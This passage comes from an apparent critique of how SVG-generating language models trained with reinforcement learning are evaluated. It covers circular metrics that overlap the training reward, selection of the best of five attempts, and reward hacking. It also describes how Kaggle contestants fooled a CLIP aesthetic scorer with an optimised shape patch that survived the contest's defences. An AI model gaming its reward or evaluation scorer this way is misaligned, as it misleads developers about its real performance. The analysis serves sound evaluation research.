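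The grades predict the order of the opponents fairly well, but not the size of the gaps between them. GPT-5-mini grades OmniSVG far below Qwen3-32B, yet the human evaluators preferred the rubric-trained model to each of them about equally often. It also grades VectorFusion well below the rubric-trained model, but the evaluators saw little difference between the two. A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 in this grade can therefore correspond to a large human preference or to almost none.

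Files that failed to render counted as losses in the human study but were left out of the grades. Only 68% of JanusCoder's icons and 69% of its illustrations rendered, so many of its losses may be due to missing pictures rather than bad ones. The grades for Qwen3-8B are slightly too high because they leave out the files that did not render, about 5% of its icons and 11% of its illustrations.

One of the grades is also hard to reproduce. In the main comparison, Qwen3-32B scores 0.651 on illustrations and 0.681 on icons. In a later table, averaged over five runs, it scores 0.585 and 0.566, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.026. These gaps are too large to be chance variation between runs. The CLIP scores differ in the opposite direction, rising on illustrations from 0.224 to 0.265. The set-up must have changed, but Ran and colleagues don't explain how.

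The choice of table affects a central claim. On icons, the rubric-trained model ties with a model four times its size in the earlier table (0.683 against 0.681) but clearly beats it in the later one (0.662 against 0.566). The evaluators preferred the smaller model by 84 to 43, which fits the later table better.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when it measures success with the training reward or a closely related metric. A rise in such a score shows that the optimiser worked, but the evaluation is likely to share any fault in the reward.

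The text-to-SVG results of Rodriguez and colleagues, who developed RLRF, have this problem. Qwen2.5-VL-7B provided the reward by judging whether a drawing matched its description. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model of the same family, provided the main evaluation by rating the drawings from 0 to 5. The overlap may be even closer, because in their account of reward hacking they mention adding a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 evaluator to the reward.

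On captions of photographs, training raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rating of the 8-billion-parameter model from 2.74 to 3.65, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.37 and GPT-4o at 2.43. CLIP scores put the trained model last, at 24.4, behind Claude at 27.4 and GPT-4o at 25.0. CLIP is a weak measure of the quality of vector drawings, so this doesn't show that the trained model was worse. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B also agreed less with people than the other judges did on text-to-SVG in *VectorGym*, although it had different instructions there. Without human ratings, it is safer to conclude that training improved the model than that the model overtook Claude.

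In a clearer case from *VectorGym*, Rodriguez and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four tasks at once, including describing an SVG in words. The reward for that task was the similarity between the model's description and a human one, measured by the text network BGE-M3. The benchmark's score for descriptions averages three numbers, including this same BGE-M3 similarity.

After training, the model had the highest BGE-M3 similarity of all the systems tested, at 79.8. But the judge scored its descriptions only 35.8 out of 100, compared with 46.0 for GPT-4o and 70.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The judge may score short or unusual descriptions too low, but the gap is large.

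This affects the headline result that the small model beats GPT-4o over the four tasks, by 66.05 to 64.93. If the score for descriptions leaves out BGE-M3 and averages the other two numbers, GPT-4o is slightly ahead overall, by 62.16 to 61.96. The model's gains in drawing don't depend on this. For example, the judge's score for its text-to-SVG drawings rose from 55.2 to 72.8, and the judge was not part of the reward.

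Partial overlap is harder to spot. Rodriguez and colleagues report that both the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter RLRF models gained DINO similarity but lost SSIM outside their training data.

| Test set | MSE (lower is better) | SSIM | DINO | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 6.74 → 5.42 | 81.4 → 72.2 | 89.3 → 93.3 | 25.8 → 22.8 |
| Fonts | 7.42 → 5.04 | 89.2 → 87.4 | 90.0 → 94.0 | 10.2 → 7.8 |
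| Icons | 5.56 → 6.13 | 89.1 → 82.6 | 85.9 → 91.2 | 12.7 → 11.6 |

DINO scores are not independent evidence here, because the reward included DreamSim, which uses DINO features. SSIM and LPIPS were both outside the reward, but SSIM fell on every set while LPIPS improved. The drawings probably became more like their targets in some visible way but less like them in local structure. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the SSIM decline on icons to the icons' thin lines. This can't be the whole explanation, because SSIM fell furthest on emojis, which consist mostly of filled shapes. Human comparisons would show which metric to trust.

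### The best of five attempts

RLRF's image-to-SVG results use the attempt with the lowest MSE out of five. If the errors of the five attempts follow a bell curve, the best is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one. Selection improves the reported score even more when a model sometimes fails completely. If one attempt in five falls into a loop of repeated commands, a user who generates one SVG gets a useless file 20% of the time. All five attempts fail for only about one image in 3,000, so the reported average leaves out nearly all the failures.

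Selecting from five attempts per image may understate the benefit of reinforcement learning, because the supervised model fails more often and so has more to gain from extra attempts. The selection matters more for comparisons with outside systems. Rodriguez and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o and the other general models also had five attempts. If they had only one, part of RLRF's lead comes from the selection.

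Choosing the best of five candidates by MSE also improves MSE most directly. LPIPS, SSIM and DINO similarity improve only to the extent that the candidate with the lowest MSE also scores better on them. Reporting the average over all five candidates alongside the best result would separate the model's performance from the effect of selection.

### A public contest

In 2025 the data-science platform Kaggle ran a contest, "Drawing with LLMs", that put an automatic score in front of people who were trying to maximise it. Entrants wrote programs that turned short descriptions into SVG files. The score combined $V$, a vision-language model's success in answering questions about the picture, with $A$, an aesthetic score computed from CLIP features:

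$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,V A}{\beta^2 V + A} \times O.$$

The fraction is a weighted harmonic mean, with $\beta$ setting the balance between the two scores. It is low whenever either score is low, so making a wrong picture attractive helped an entrant less than it would have if the scores were added. The factor $O$ penalised readable text, which stopped entrants from scoring well by writing the description on the canvas.

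Before scoring each picture, the contest's code also cropped and resized it slightly, compressed it as a JPEG and applied smoothing filters. These steps remove the fine patterns that usually mislead a neural network, such as the nearly invisible changes that Croce and colleagues used to fool DreamSim.

Contestants still raised the aesthetic score by optimising a small patch of shapes and adding it to their drawings, whatever the drawings depicted. Distortions aimed at fine noise do much less to shapes several pixels wide, so a patch built from such shapes can keep its effect.

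People optimised the patch directly, knowing the scorer's formula and able to run it on their own computers. This differs from reinforcement learning, where a policy would have to discover an exploit while receiving only a number for each drawing. The patch still shows that a CLIP-based aesthetic score can reward something unrelated to the picture, even after its designers have added defences, and that ordinary SVG shapes are enough to exploit it.
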